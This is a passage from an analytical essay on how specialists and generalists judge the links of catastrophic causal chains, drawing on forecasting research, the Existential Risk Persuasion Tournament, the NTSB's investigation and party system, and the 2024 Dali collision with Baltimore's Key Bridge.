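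The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the subject, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins.

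Someone who coordinates specialists needs interactional expertise, but not contributory expertise. But Collins took a very long time to acquire interactional expertise in one field, and a causal chain may run through six. The test of his fluency consisted of written questions, so it doesn't show that he would have noticed a fault in a detector.

### Choosing between specialists

When specialists disagree, the analyst has to choose between them without being able to judge the subject directly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' assessments of their competence (including formal qualifications), signs of self-interest or bias, and track records.

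An analyst can compare experts' arguments even about a catastrophe that has never happened. A layperson can't judge most of the technical claims, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves several unanswered. Goldman warns, however, that a skilled debater can seem better informed than he or she is. Qualifications also help if the causal link belongs to an established field. A degree in hydrology shows that other hydrologists were satisfied with the holder's grasp of their methods, but there is no equivalent for predicting the collapse of civilisation.

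Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it looks, and Goldman uses probability theory to show why. If expert X already believes a hypothesis H, learning that expert Y also believes it multiplies the odds of H by

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

An expert's agreement with a colleague adds no evidence if the expert would agree just as readily when the colleague is wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1). Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Starting from even odds, one endorsement raises the probability to 80%. A second, equally good expert who reached the same view independently raises it to 94%, but one who would have copied the first regardless leaves it at 80%. People who study an unprecedented catastrophe may all rely on the same few models, so an analyst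 should ask how each of them reached their view before counting how many agree.

Information about experts' interests is often the easiest kind for a layperson to get. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The owner of a power plant has an obvious interest in a low estimate of its risks. People who study a danger may have the opposite bias, because they gain attention and funding if others believe it is large. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for an outsider to detect.

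Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson can't work out when the next eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. Analysts lack this evidence for unprecedented catastrophes. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and nobody would survive to check a correct prediction. Analysts can instead look at experts' records on links in the causal chain that do recur, such as floods and pump failures, or score experts on test questions with known answers. Goldman adds that experts with proven records lend some credibility to the people they train, so a young hydrologist may deserve trust about a flood without having predicted one.

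*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues, more pessimistically, that laypeople can't reliably get from doubt to a better-justified judgement when experts disagree. If that is right, an analyst with two credible estimates for a link in the causal chain should carry both through the calculation and report how far the answers differ.

### When an expert's intuition is reliable

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people with very good intuition, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree when they wrote their joint paper, but mostly agreed. They conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid clues about what will happen, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them. Learning depends on feedback, which must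 be immediate and accurate, according to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*.

The conditions give very different answers for different links, even within one disaster.

| Judgement | Is the environment regular? | Does the expert get prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a generator will start in a routine test | Yes | Yes, at every test |
| How a frail patient will cope with a long journey | Fairly | Yes, within days or weeks |
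| Whether the generator will start after an earthquake and a flood | Fairly | Very rarely |
| How governments will respond to a worldwide food shortage | No | Almost never |
| Whether an unprecedented chain will run to its end | Only if every link is regular | Never |

Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. For example, weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at spotting fraud. An analyst also can't rely on how sure a specialist sounds, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one, and people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is weak.

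Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. With rare disasters, the misleading feedback is that nothing happens. If a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, an engineer who works there for 40 years has a 96% chance of never seeing one. An engineer who wrongly believes the chance is one in a million will therefore probably never see an accident that corrects the mistake.

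The conditions apply to intuition, but specialists can also calculate. Astronomers predict eclipses far in advance because they know the mechanics, and TEPCO's trial calculation gave a wave of about 15 metres although no living engineer had seen one that high at the plant. So for any link that doesn't meet the conditions, the analyst should ask whether the specialist's estimate comes from a well-tested model or from intuition.

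### How accurate specialists' forecasts have been

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting and published it as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. The experts did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened.

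Specialists forecasting in their own field were no more accurate than experts from other fields, which is the most important result for causal chains. Some were worse, and those who explained everything with one big idea did particularly badly on long-range questions about their own subject, perhaps because they knew enough to build a convincing story around any prediction.

Tetlock's experts did clearly better than undergraduates who had read short briefings, so Kahneman and Klein go a little too far when they say the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Some knowledge seems to help a good deal, but the benefit of learning more soon runs out. Kahneman and Klein attribute the experts' poor results to the task, since large historical developments may be too complex for anyone to predict years ahead. In later tournaments, where most questions resolved within a year, Tetlock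 and his colleagues did find consistently accurate people, most of them generalists, whom they called *superforecasters*.

Politics is unusually irregular, so Tetlock's study is weak evidence about how well specialists judge valves or kidneys. But specialists can also be overconfident about physical cause and effect. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range intended to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, that would happen only once in 128 tries. However, all seven were judging the same embankment, so a single unexpected result may have caused all the misses.

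Slovic and colleagues also give an example in which an outsider's crude figure may have been useful. About 1 in 300 new dams failed when first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a new dam's probability of failure. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who were certain that they had solved the many problems that arose during construction. Those engineers knew far more about the dam than any outsider did, but someone who knew only the general failure rate would at least not have treated the risk as zero.

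A study of clinical psychologists helps explain how people can know a subject well and still judge it badly. Kahneman and Klein describe how the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles which of 861 patients were psychotic and which neurotic. He then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The clinicians evidently had some idea which test scores mattered, since the formulas were based only on their judgements, but they applied that knowledge less consistently than the formulas did.

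### Branches missing from a fault tree

A causal chain can also go wrong because nobody thought of a link, and specialists may not notice the gap. Slovic and colleagues tested this in 1978 with a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure, in this case a car not starting, into branches. One group of students saw six named branches, such as battery or fuel problems, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw the tree without three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

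Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". One of the shorter versions left out the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief (such as vandalism). If students had noticed, they would have added the share of those branches to "all other problems", for a total of 46.8%. They only doubled the 7.8% and gave most of the rest to the branches they could see, which made those causes look more important. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall.

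The researchers repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The mechanics were nearly as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, even though the omissions were not obscure. Every mechanic knows that cars have ignition systems, and would surely have listed ignition if asked for the causes of a starting failure.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, reports better results for experts. People who knew more about the subject still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches, but they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less. So expertise probably gives some protection, though not enough to rely on. In both studies, people were judging a list that someone else had written. An analyst who sends a specialist a finished chain and asks for comments risks repeating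 the mechanics' mistake. It is safer to ask for the specialist's own list before showing them the analyst's.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, compared specialists' forecasts of global catastrophes with those of superforecasters. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on artificial intelligence, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored in time to award prizes, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers.

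The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster at 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI, where the median specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction and the median superforecaster 0.38%. For natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and volcanic super-eruptions, both groups gave about 0.004%. The geological record gives forecasters a starting point for those risks, which fits the idea that the regularity of events matters more than who is forecasting them.

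The experts and superforecasters debated for months, exchanged millions of words and had a financial reason to persuade each other, but neither group moved much toward the other. Both had some reason to keep their views. The superforecasters had proven records, although only on questions that resolved within a year or so. The experts knew more about the technology, but people who already fear a technology are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' opinions may therefore have been less independent than their number suggests.

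By 2025 the institute could score some of the short-range forecasts. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the AI specialists 8.6%. Across this question and three others about AI benchmarks, the specialists had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

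This is some evidence that specialists are better at judging a link in their own field, in this case how fast the technology improves. The evidence is fairly weak, because all four questions depend on the same trend, and anyone who was generally optimistic about AI would have scored well on them. We also can't infer from it who was right about extinction, because a forecaster can be right that AI will improve quickly and wrong about whether it will then escape control, which is a different link. The institute found no relationship between people's accuracy on short-range questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

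### Dividing the work

Specialists have their clearest advantage in explaining how a link in a causal chain works. They know which signs matter in a newborn and which valves close when the control power fails, and a generalist would have little chance of working this out alone. Their advantage in estimating the probability of a link depends on how often they have seen the result. A geriatrician's estimate of how many patients will survive a journey is worth more than a superforecaster's. But there is no good reason to prefer a political scientist's estimate of how governments will respond to an unprecedented famine to that of a generalist with a strong forecasting record.

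Specialists should help estimate probabilities as well as explain. The explanation has to come first, because a superforecaster who hasn't heard about the valves may give a badly wrong number. Several people, including the specialist, can then estimate the probability separately, and a large gap between their answers is a reason to ask what each of them was assuming.

Nobody in these studies reliably noticed what a list left out. The mechanics missed gaps in a list of causes they dealt with every week, and a global catastrophe has many more possible causes, with which people have far less experience. Asking several specialists to write their own lists before seeing each other's should catch some of the omissions within each field. It helps less with links between fields, because each specialist can reasonably assume someone else has listed them.

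## How the National Transportation Safety Board builds an investigation team

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, sends a standard set of specialists to a major accident before anyone knows which of them it will need, because people who study a list of causes tend to overlook what isn't on it. It makes one official responsible for communication between the specialists, who can each assume that someone else is covering questions that fall between their fields. The NTSB also relies heavily on experts employed by the companies involved, which is the most disputed part of its method.

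### Mandate and launch

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, then made it independent in 1974 because investigators may have to criticise the department's rules. According to *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board*, a briefing for Congress (Elias, 2006), the NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States but is more selective about other kinds of transport. For example, it investigates railway accidents that kill someone, involve a passenger train or do a lot of damage, and only some road accidents.

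An NTSB investigation aims to establish the facts, determine the *probable cause* and recommend ways to prevent a repeat. Probable cause is the NTSB's official finding about why the accident happened, and it can include several causes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB does not decide who is to blame or liable. Its investigators can enter the site, take possession of wreckage and issue subpoenas, and they alone decide how to test the evidence.

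The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* (2002) describes a major investigation from the first phone call to the final vote, and the agency's more recent guidance follows the same outline. When a communications centre learns of a crash, it alerts the investigator on duty and the head of major investigations. The director of aviation safety then decides, with the chairman or another senior official, whether to send a *go team*, a group of investigators on call for major accidents. Its members should be able to reach the airport within about two hours. Someone from the nearest regional office usually goes ahead to take charge of the site.

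The director has to choose the specialists while the early reports are incomplete and often wrong. A runway collision normally calls for experts in air traffic control and flight operations, and signs of a malfunction call for experts in structures, systems, engines and maintenance records. If it is unclear whether a specialist is needed, the manual advises bringing them and sending them home later if they are not. Accidents involving large or new types of airliner normally get a large team whatever the early reports suggest.

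The weak version of the case for consultation requires someone to decide which causal links are uncertain and decisive, possibly before anyone qualified has looked at them. The NTSB handles this difficulty well by letting specialists look first. An unnecessary trip wastes a few days of one person's time, but evidence at a crash site may be gone by the time anyone realises that a specialist is missing.

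The NTSB doesn't always assign a separate specialist to each field. On a smaller team, one person may cover structures, systems, engines and maintenance records, and another may cover operations, air traffic control, weather and human performance.

### Working groups

The *investigator-in-charge* is the senior official who organises and leads the investigation. One of the NTSB's five politically appointed members often travels with the team as its spokesperson, but the investigator-in-charge still runs the work on site and keeps managing the investigation until the members adopt the final report. Each NTSB specialist on the team chairs a working group in his or her own field. The NTSB gives these examples for aviation:

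| Group | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Operations | The history of the flight, and the crew's duties in the days before it |
| Structures | The wreckage and the accident scene, including the angle of impact |
| Powerplants | Engines, propellers and engine accessories |
| Systems | Hydraulic, electrical and pneumatic parts, instruments and flight controls |
| Air traffic control | Radar and other tracking data, and what controllers and pilots said to each other |
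| Weather | Weather data for a wide area around the scene, sometimes from local television stations |
| Human performance | Fatigue, drugs, medical history, training, workload and the design of equipment |
| Survival factors | Impact forces, injuries, evacuation and rescue |

Other groups may study aircraft performance, maintenance records or the metal of a broken part. The groups that analyse the flight data recorder and the cockpit voice recorder work at headquarters in Washington. The investigator-in-charge can form more groups, for instance to interview witnesses or examine the airport firefighters' response.

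A fixed list like this has an advantage over asking people to think of possible causes, because it includes a meteorologist even when nobody suspects the weather. The survival factors group also follows the causal chain past the crash, to find out why people died who might have lived. Japan's planners neglected that part of the chain when they prepared to evacuate hospitals around Fukushima.

The specialist groups vary with the type of accident. According to the NTSB's 2024 guidance, *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*, any investigation may have groups for operations, weather, human performance, survival factors, maintenance records and vehicle recorders. Railway investigations add groups for track and signals. Road investigations add groups for the vehicle, the company that ran it and the road, and sometimes a group that maps the scene. Marine investigations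 add an engineering group. The guidance lists no group specific to pipelines, but a metallurgist is an obvious choice to examine a ruptured pipe. Some accidents need specialists from more than one mode of transport, such as the 2024 ship strike that brought down a road bridge in Baltimore.

Specialists can also join after an investigation has begun. If investigators come to suspect a valve whose maker has nobody on the team, the investigator-in-charge can admit the maker, have its representative sign the rules and let its engineers take part in the tests. He or she can also share only the facts it needs with the maker, or use a laboratory's help without giving it any official status. When two groups are pursuing the same question, the investigator-in-charge can have them work together, giving each a separate part. For example, if maintenance training becomes an issue, the systems, structures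 and maintenance records groups might study it jointly.

### Meetings and handovers

A major aviation investigation can involve more than 100 technical specialists from as many as a dozen outside organisations. They first gather for an organisational meeting, usually in a hotel near the site. The investigator-in-charge asks reporters and lawyers to leave, names the organisations that will take part and assigns their experts to groups. From then on, those experts answer to the NTSB specialist who chairs their group, not to their employers, on anything to do with the accident.

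The groups hold a progress meeting each evening. Each chairman has five to ten minutes to present the day's main facts, explain the next day's plans and ask other groups for help. Nobody may discuss what the facts imply about the cause. The rule probably protects the groups from each other's early theories. If the systems group announced on the second day that a rudder had jammed, the others might start looking for evidence that fit.

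The rule also delays connecting one field's results with another's, a step that nobody took at Fukushima. At the NTSB, this is part of the job of the investigator-in-charge, who has to know what every group has found, make sure the groups know about each other's findings, look for gaps and contradictions between them, and check that each relevant issue has a group covering it. The manual also recommends separate morning meetings with NTSB staff, who may be reluctant to raise a problem in front of the companies, and with the companies' coordinators.

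Leading the team takes someone who can talk to both metallurgists and meteorologists without being a specialist in either field. The NTSB chooses senior investigators with years of experience at the agency and in the industry. This approach suits accident investigation because the same specialities recur across accidents. It would be much harder to find such a person for a causal chain that nobody had investigated before.

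Before leaving the site, each group produces one official set of field notes. Every member has to sign it, and anyone who disagrees with part of it has to say so in writing. I think this is one of the cleverest parts of the procedure, because competing companies commit to a shared record before any of them can be sure whom it will hurt.

### From the facts to a probable cause

Work at the site usually lasts four to ten days. The groups then go wherever the evidence is, such as an engine workshop or the airline's training base. Each chairman writes a factual report and shows a draft to the group. Members can object to the draft but can't block the report. A company that still disagrees can put its objection in a letter for the public file.

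The members may also vote to hold a public hearing, typically four to eight months after the accident. A hearing usually covers about five safety issues, and for each issue investigators question witnesses who know about it. If one issue is how an airline trained its pilots, for example, they may call the person who ran the training and the official who approved it.

The outside organisations can submit their own written conclusions and recommendations, which become public. Each group's chairman writes an analysis of what the group's facts imply. NTSB staff use these analyses, which the outside organisations never see, to draft the final report.

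The five members then debate the draft in public and vote on the probable cause and the recommendations. The president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same political party. At least three must have technical qualifications or a knowledge of transport safety, so as many as two may not be specialists in any relevant field.

### The party system

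The NTSB admits outside organisations, called *parties*, to an investigation for their technical knowledge. They are typically airlines, manufacturers or trade unions. A party's people, products or activities must have been involved in the accident, and it must be able to supply qualified technical staff. Apart from a few government bodies, no organisation has a right to join, and the NTSB can remove a party that withholds information or disobeys instructions.

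The NTSB uses this arrangement mainly because it is very small for the work it does. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, about 400 employees handle about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 500 accidents in other modes of transportation. Ewing, an aviation journalist, reports that the agency's chair told Congress in 2025 that it had 427 employees and almost 1,250 open investigations. The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* (2026) requests the equivalent of 445 full-time staff. Hall, in *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, doubted that the NTSB could finish its investigations promptly without either the parties or far more resources.

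Most accidents get far less than a full go team. The NTSB uses the method described above mostly for airliners, partly because of the cost. Featherston and Sterman found in *Fly By* that from 2015 to 2023 the agency initially planned to send its own staff to only about 14% of the aviation events it investigated each year. It sent nobody to at least a fifth of fatal ones, often leaving the on-site work to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. John Goglia, a former NTSB member, told them that the agency risks missing important details this way and that FAA staff are not an adequate substitute. The NTSB replied that it keeps control of every investigation.

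Even a much larger agency would need to ask the manufacturer how a particular valve works, so the NTSB's small staff only partly explains the party system. The system also lets companies learn about a fault early and start fixing it. The FAA, which by law is a party to every aviation investigation, needs to learn about faults early too, because it may have to ground an aircraft or change a rule long before the final report appears. Its representatives aren't supposed to use the investigation to gather evidence for penalties.

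The NTSB bars anyone who holds a legal position or represents claimants or insurers from serving as a party representative. Party representatives, except those from federal agencies such as the FAA, must sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which includes a promise that they are not there to prepare for a lawsuit. The regulations describe an investigation as fact-finding with no opposing sides, which would be hard to maintain with lawyers trying to win a case. Engineers might also be less frank about a weakness in their product if the people suing their employer were present.

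The NTSB does the analysis alone because the outside specialists who help collect the facts may work for companies with a stake in the findings. An engine maker's engineer is the best person to explain how a fan blade is made, but shouldn't be the one to decide whether the blade or the airline's maintenance was at fault. The separation isn't perfect, since whoever helps collect the facts can influence which ones the analysts see.

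### Experts with something to lose

The main criticism of the party system is that the experts who help find the facts work for companies that could lose enormous sums. In the late 1990s the NTSB commissioned the research institute RAND to study the problem. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield et al., 2000) concluded that the arrangement worked well in most circumstances, but that its conflicts of interest could damage the integrity of an investigation, or appear to. It also found that a lack of training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened the agency's ability to lead investigations. This makes the conflict of interest worse, because an overstretched investigator is less able to challenge a manufacturer's engineers.

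TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded near New York in 1996, killing 230 people. Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) describes how investigators wanted to know whether air conditioning equipment near the centre fuel tank had helped create flammable vapour. Boeing said it had no studies that could answer the question. It did have a relevant study, which had come up at a conference about the military version of the 747, but getting it released took three years and a Senate subcommittee chairman's help. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its civil and military divisions.

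Defenders of the system think the parties keep each other honest. An airline would like the fault to lie with the aircraft, the manufacturer would like to blame the pilots, and the pilots' union will resist that. In a speech shortly before RAND published its report, Hall said the system "creates a healthy tension among the parties". He pointed out that Boeing had found a flaw in its own tests that could jam the 737's rudder, and had reported it to investigators even though the redesign would cost well over $100 million.

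This argument works better for some kinds of evidence than for others. If an airline's engineer misreads a maintenance record in the airline's favour, the manufacturer's engineer has the knowledge and the motive to object. But no other party could have produced Boeing's study of the fuel tank, because no other party knew it existed. Opposing interests also don't help when two parties both prefer to keep quiet. After a 737 crashed in Colorado in 1991, Boeing and United Airlines found rudder problems on another 737 during routine maintenance and ran tests before telling the NTSB, which criticised them publicly.

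Salon also quotes Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator who had led groups of party experts. Asked whether parties had ever deliberately delayed, shaded the truth or misled him, he answered, "All the time." By then he was a private investigator, and some of the other critics were lawyers for victims' families, so they had interests of their own. The families still have a fair complaint, because the rules exclude lawyers on both sides but bar engineers hired by the families while allowing those employed by a likely defendant. Lebow thought that admitting the families' lawyers would set off a rush to sign up clients. Lebow also thought that families have no technical knowledge to offer, but that objection doesn't apply to engineers they might hire.

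RAND recommended keeping the parties and adding experts with less at stake, from universities, government laboratories and private consultancies, as full members of the investigation instead of occasional advisers. By 2006, according to Elias, the NTSB had a formal agreement with NASA and worked closely with several military laboratories, but these organizations and the academics it consulted still mostly played a supporting role. The NTSB's guidance for parties allows outside consultants into working groups only in "extremely rare circumstances", because the agency wants people who know the particular product.

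I think RAND was right about analysis, but its remedy helps less with the problem in the TWA case. A university engineer could have checked Boeing's calculations about a hot fuel tank, but wouldn't have known there was a study to ask for. Investigators can get such documents only if they have the power to demand them and a credible threat of punishment. The NTSB had the power, but Salon reported that it rarely used subpoenas and preferred to rely on trust.

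Parties can also put pressure on the members who vote. In November 2001 American Airlines Flight 587 lost its tail fin and crashed in New York. Ellen Engleman Conners, who chaired the NTSB when the investigation ended, said that both the airline and Airbus, the manufacturer, had lobbied members intensely over the wording of the report. She thought the lobbying had caused delay but hadn't changed any result. But the members split over the probable cause. With two members dissenting, the majority reversed the order the staff had proposed, giving more weight to the design of the rudder controls and less to the airline's pilot training. The majority had a respectable reason, since the NTSB had already made its recommendations on training and wanted to draw attention to the new ones on design. Elias argues that the public can't easily tell such a reason from the effect of lobbying.

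Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch does not use formal parties or a vote. Its own inspectors conduct the investigation, specialists from manufacturers and airlines assist as advisers, and the chief inspector is responsible for the report. This avoids public bargaining over the order of the causes and gives companies less official standing to press their case. But British inspectors still have to ask the manufacturer how its aircraft works, so they too depend on experts with a stake in the outcome. The NTSB uses a similar arrangement for foreign companies, which take part as advisers to a representative of their own government.

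### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The investigation took a year and, according to the NTSB (2026), produced more than 19,000 pages of public evidence, 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

The NTSB put much of the blame on the FAA. It found that the FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport with nothing to keep them apart from airliners, and had failed to review its own data or act on recommendations to move the helicopters away (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). None of the standard working groups is devoted to how a regulator makes decisions, so investigators evidently weren't limited to the listed specialities. The FAA is a party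 to every aviation investigation, so this is at least one case in which the NTSB criticized a powerful party.

The investigators also simulated the accident with ADS-B In, a system that receives position broadcasts from other aircraft and can warn the crew of a collision. Most aircraft in busy US airspace must broadcast their position, but they don't have to carry ADS-B In. In the simulation, the jet's crew received a first alert 59 seconds before impact and another at 35 seconds. The NTSB recommended making the system compulsory, as it had done before.

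However, the NTSB can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. In September 2026 it labelled the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations "unacceptable", including the one on ADS-B In. By then the FAA had issued a directive to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart and finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities. Its head had said in July that the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The Senate unanimously passed a bill on the subject in December 2025, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds needed in the House under fast-track rules. The House passed a broader bill by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026, after changes that would address the NTSB's recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026). In mid-September, the NTSB's chair and some of the victims' families were still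 asking Congress to finish the legislation.

The NTSB assigns this label itself and uses it for slow responses and alternatives it considers inadequate, as well as outright refusals. Some of the 11 may still change. But Elias reports that about 83% of the more than 12,000 recommendations the NTSB made between 1967 and 2006 led to improvements it found acceptable. That figure measures how often others went along with the NTSB and doesn't show how often it was right.

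Regulators sometimes have a reason to refuse an NTSB recommendation. The NTSB wanted airlines to require child seats for passengers under two instead of letting parents hold them on their laps. The FAA objected that families would have to buy an extra ticket, and that some would drive instead, which is arguably more dangerous than flying. Whether the FAA's objection is correct depends on how parents respond to prices and how often cars crash. A structures or survival factors specialist has no special knowledge of how parents respond to prices, and the standard working groups don't include an economist.

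## Two accidents traced across fields: the Baltimore bridge and East Palestine

The NTSB recently investigated two accidents whose causes spanned several fields, and in both, something important went wrong where those fields met. In Baltimore, nobody had calculated what a modern container ship could do to a bridge from the 1970s. In East Palestine, Ohio, the manufacturer of a dangerous chemical saw no need to blow open the tank cars that held it, but the official in charge never heard this.

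### A loose wire

On 26 March 2024 the *Dali*, a 300-metre container ship, left Baltimore for Sri Lanka with 21 crew members and two harbour pilots. It lost power, struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge and brought down the main spans, killing six people who had been repairing potholes. The times below come from the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025).

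| Time before impact (min:sec) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:09 | First blackout, about 975 metres from the bridge |
| 4:01 | The main engine shuts down |
| 3:11 | The ship's electrician restores power, and the senior pilot phones for someone to close the bridge |
| 2:59 | The emergency generator connects |
| 2:05 | Second blackout |
| 1:33 | The electrician restores power again |
| 1:16 | The police at both ends of the bridge receive the order to close it |
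| 0:48 | The police have stopped all traffic |
| 0:00 | The ship hits the pier, which collapses 13 seconds later |

The ship's generators fed a high-voltage switchboard. A transformer reduced the voltage for the lights, the steering pumps and much of the other equipment. The circuit breaker in front of the transformer stayed closed only while a small control current reached it, and one of the wires carrying this current was loose. When the shipyard built the *Dali*, a worker fitted the wire's printed label too close to the tip. The label's thickness kept the tip from going all the way into its socket, so it probably rested against the clamp, where any vibration could break the contact. When the contact broke, the breaker opened as if someone had switched it off, and the monitoring system gave no warning.

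Electrical engineers took most of April to find the wire, a search that Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, compared to "hunting for a loose rivet on the Eiffel Tower" (Insurance Journal, 2025). They returned the ship to its configuration before the accident and waited for the fault to recur. A specialist from the shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, examined the breaker on 10 April and couldn't explain the blackout. Two days later the power failed again. The engineers then attached instruments to record the current, and when the power failed once more on 29 April, the recordings suggested that the fault lay upstream of the transformer. Hyundai's engineers tested the breaker's circuits one wire at a time until they found the loose one. When they pulled it out on purpose, the lights went off in the same way.

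The NTSB's materials laboratory X-rayed the socket and examined the wire under a microscope. It found damage from arcing, which happens when current jumps across a gap. A neighbouring wire, whose label covered less of the tip, went fully into an identical socket, while the loose wire did not.

Hyundai had a lot to lose from this discovery. Insurance Journal reports that the *Dali*'s owner and its operator, Synergy, are suing Hyundai over the switchboard's design. Hyundai's engineers still found the wire, in a search that included people from the Coast Guard, the owner and Synergy. This is a good result for the party system, although the fault would have been hard to hide with the others present.

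### From the wire to the engine and rudder

Someone who knew only about the wire could explain why the lights went out, but not why the propeller stopped. The main engine was a diesel, and the high-voltage switchboard still supplied its oil pumps. Marine engineers found that the engine was set to shut itself down if its cooling pressure fell, and that the cooling pumps ran on low voltage. An earlier owner had wanted this setting to meet the rules of one classification society, a private body that sets technical standards for ships. A later owner chose a society that did not require it, so Hyundai made it possible to cancel the shutdown. But the crew had only six seconds to press the cancel button, in the dark and with many other alarms sounding, and the NTSB thought it unrealistic to expect them to manage it.

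The second blackout had a different immediate cause. For at least seven months, the crew had supplied two of the generators with fuel through a pump meant for flushing the pipes. Unlike the proper fuel pumps, it had no backup and didn't restart automatically after a loss of power. So the first blackout stopped the pump, and two minutes later the generators lost fuel pressure and failed. An independent laboratory tested the fuel and found nothing wrong with it.

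Synergy had experts ashore who spoke to the crew at least daily, and its technical managers inspected the ship regularly. None of them knew how the crew was using the pump, and one manager told investigators that using it that way would not have been acceptable. The crew could have asked for advice but had no reason to, because the arrangement seemed to work.

The loss of one switchboard is a case of common-cause failure. It stopped the steering pumps, the engine's cooling pumps, the generators' fuel pump and the equipment the bow thruster needed.

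### Why the ship turned towards the pier

The *Dali* was almost exactly on course and moving at 8.9 knots in calm weather when it lost the use of its engine and rudder, so that loss alone did not mean it would hit the bridge. To explain why the ship turned, the investigators needed people who understood how ships move through narrow channels. As a ship passes between two underwater banks, the water presses on both sides of its bow. The *Dali* was passing the entrance to another dredged channel on its right, so there was a bank only on its left. The uneven pressure pushed the bow to the right, and the nearest pier stood only 60 metres outside the channel.

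The ship's data recorder stopped logging speed, heading and rudder position during the first blackout. Investigators filled part of the gap with the position signals the ship was still broadcasting to other vessels.

The NTSB also examined what the pilots and crew had tried. With the engine off, the propeller pushed no water over the rudder, so steering had little effect even after the pumps restarted. The bow thruster was useless above 5 knots. The nearest tug to respond would have needed 16 minutes. The crew released the anchor about ten seconds before impact, but the NTSB thought that releasing it as soon as the pilot gave the order would probably have made no real difference. It concluded that everyone had acted promptly, but the ship had lost engine power too close to the bridge for them to avoid it.

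### The calculation between ship and bridge

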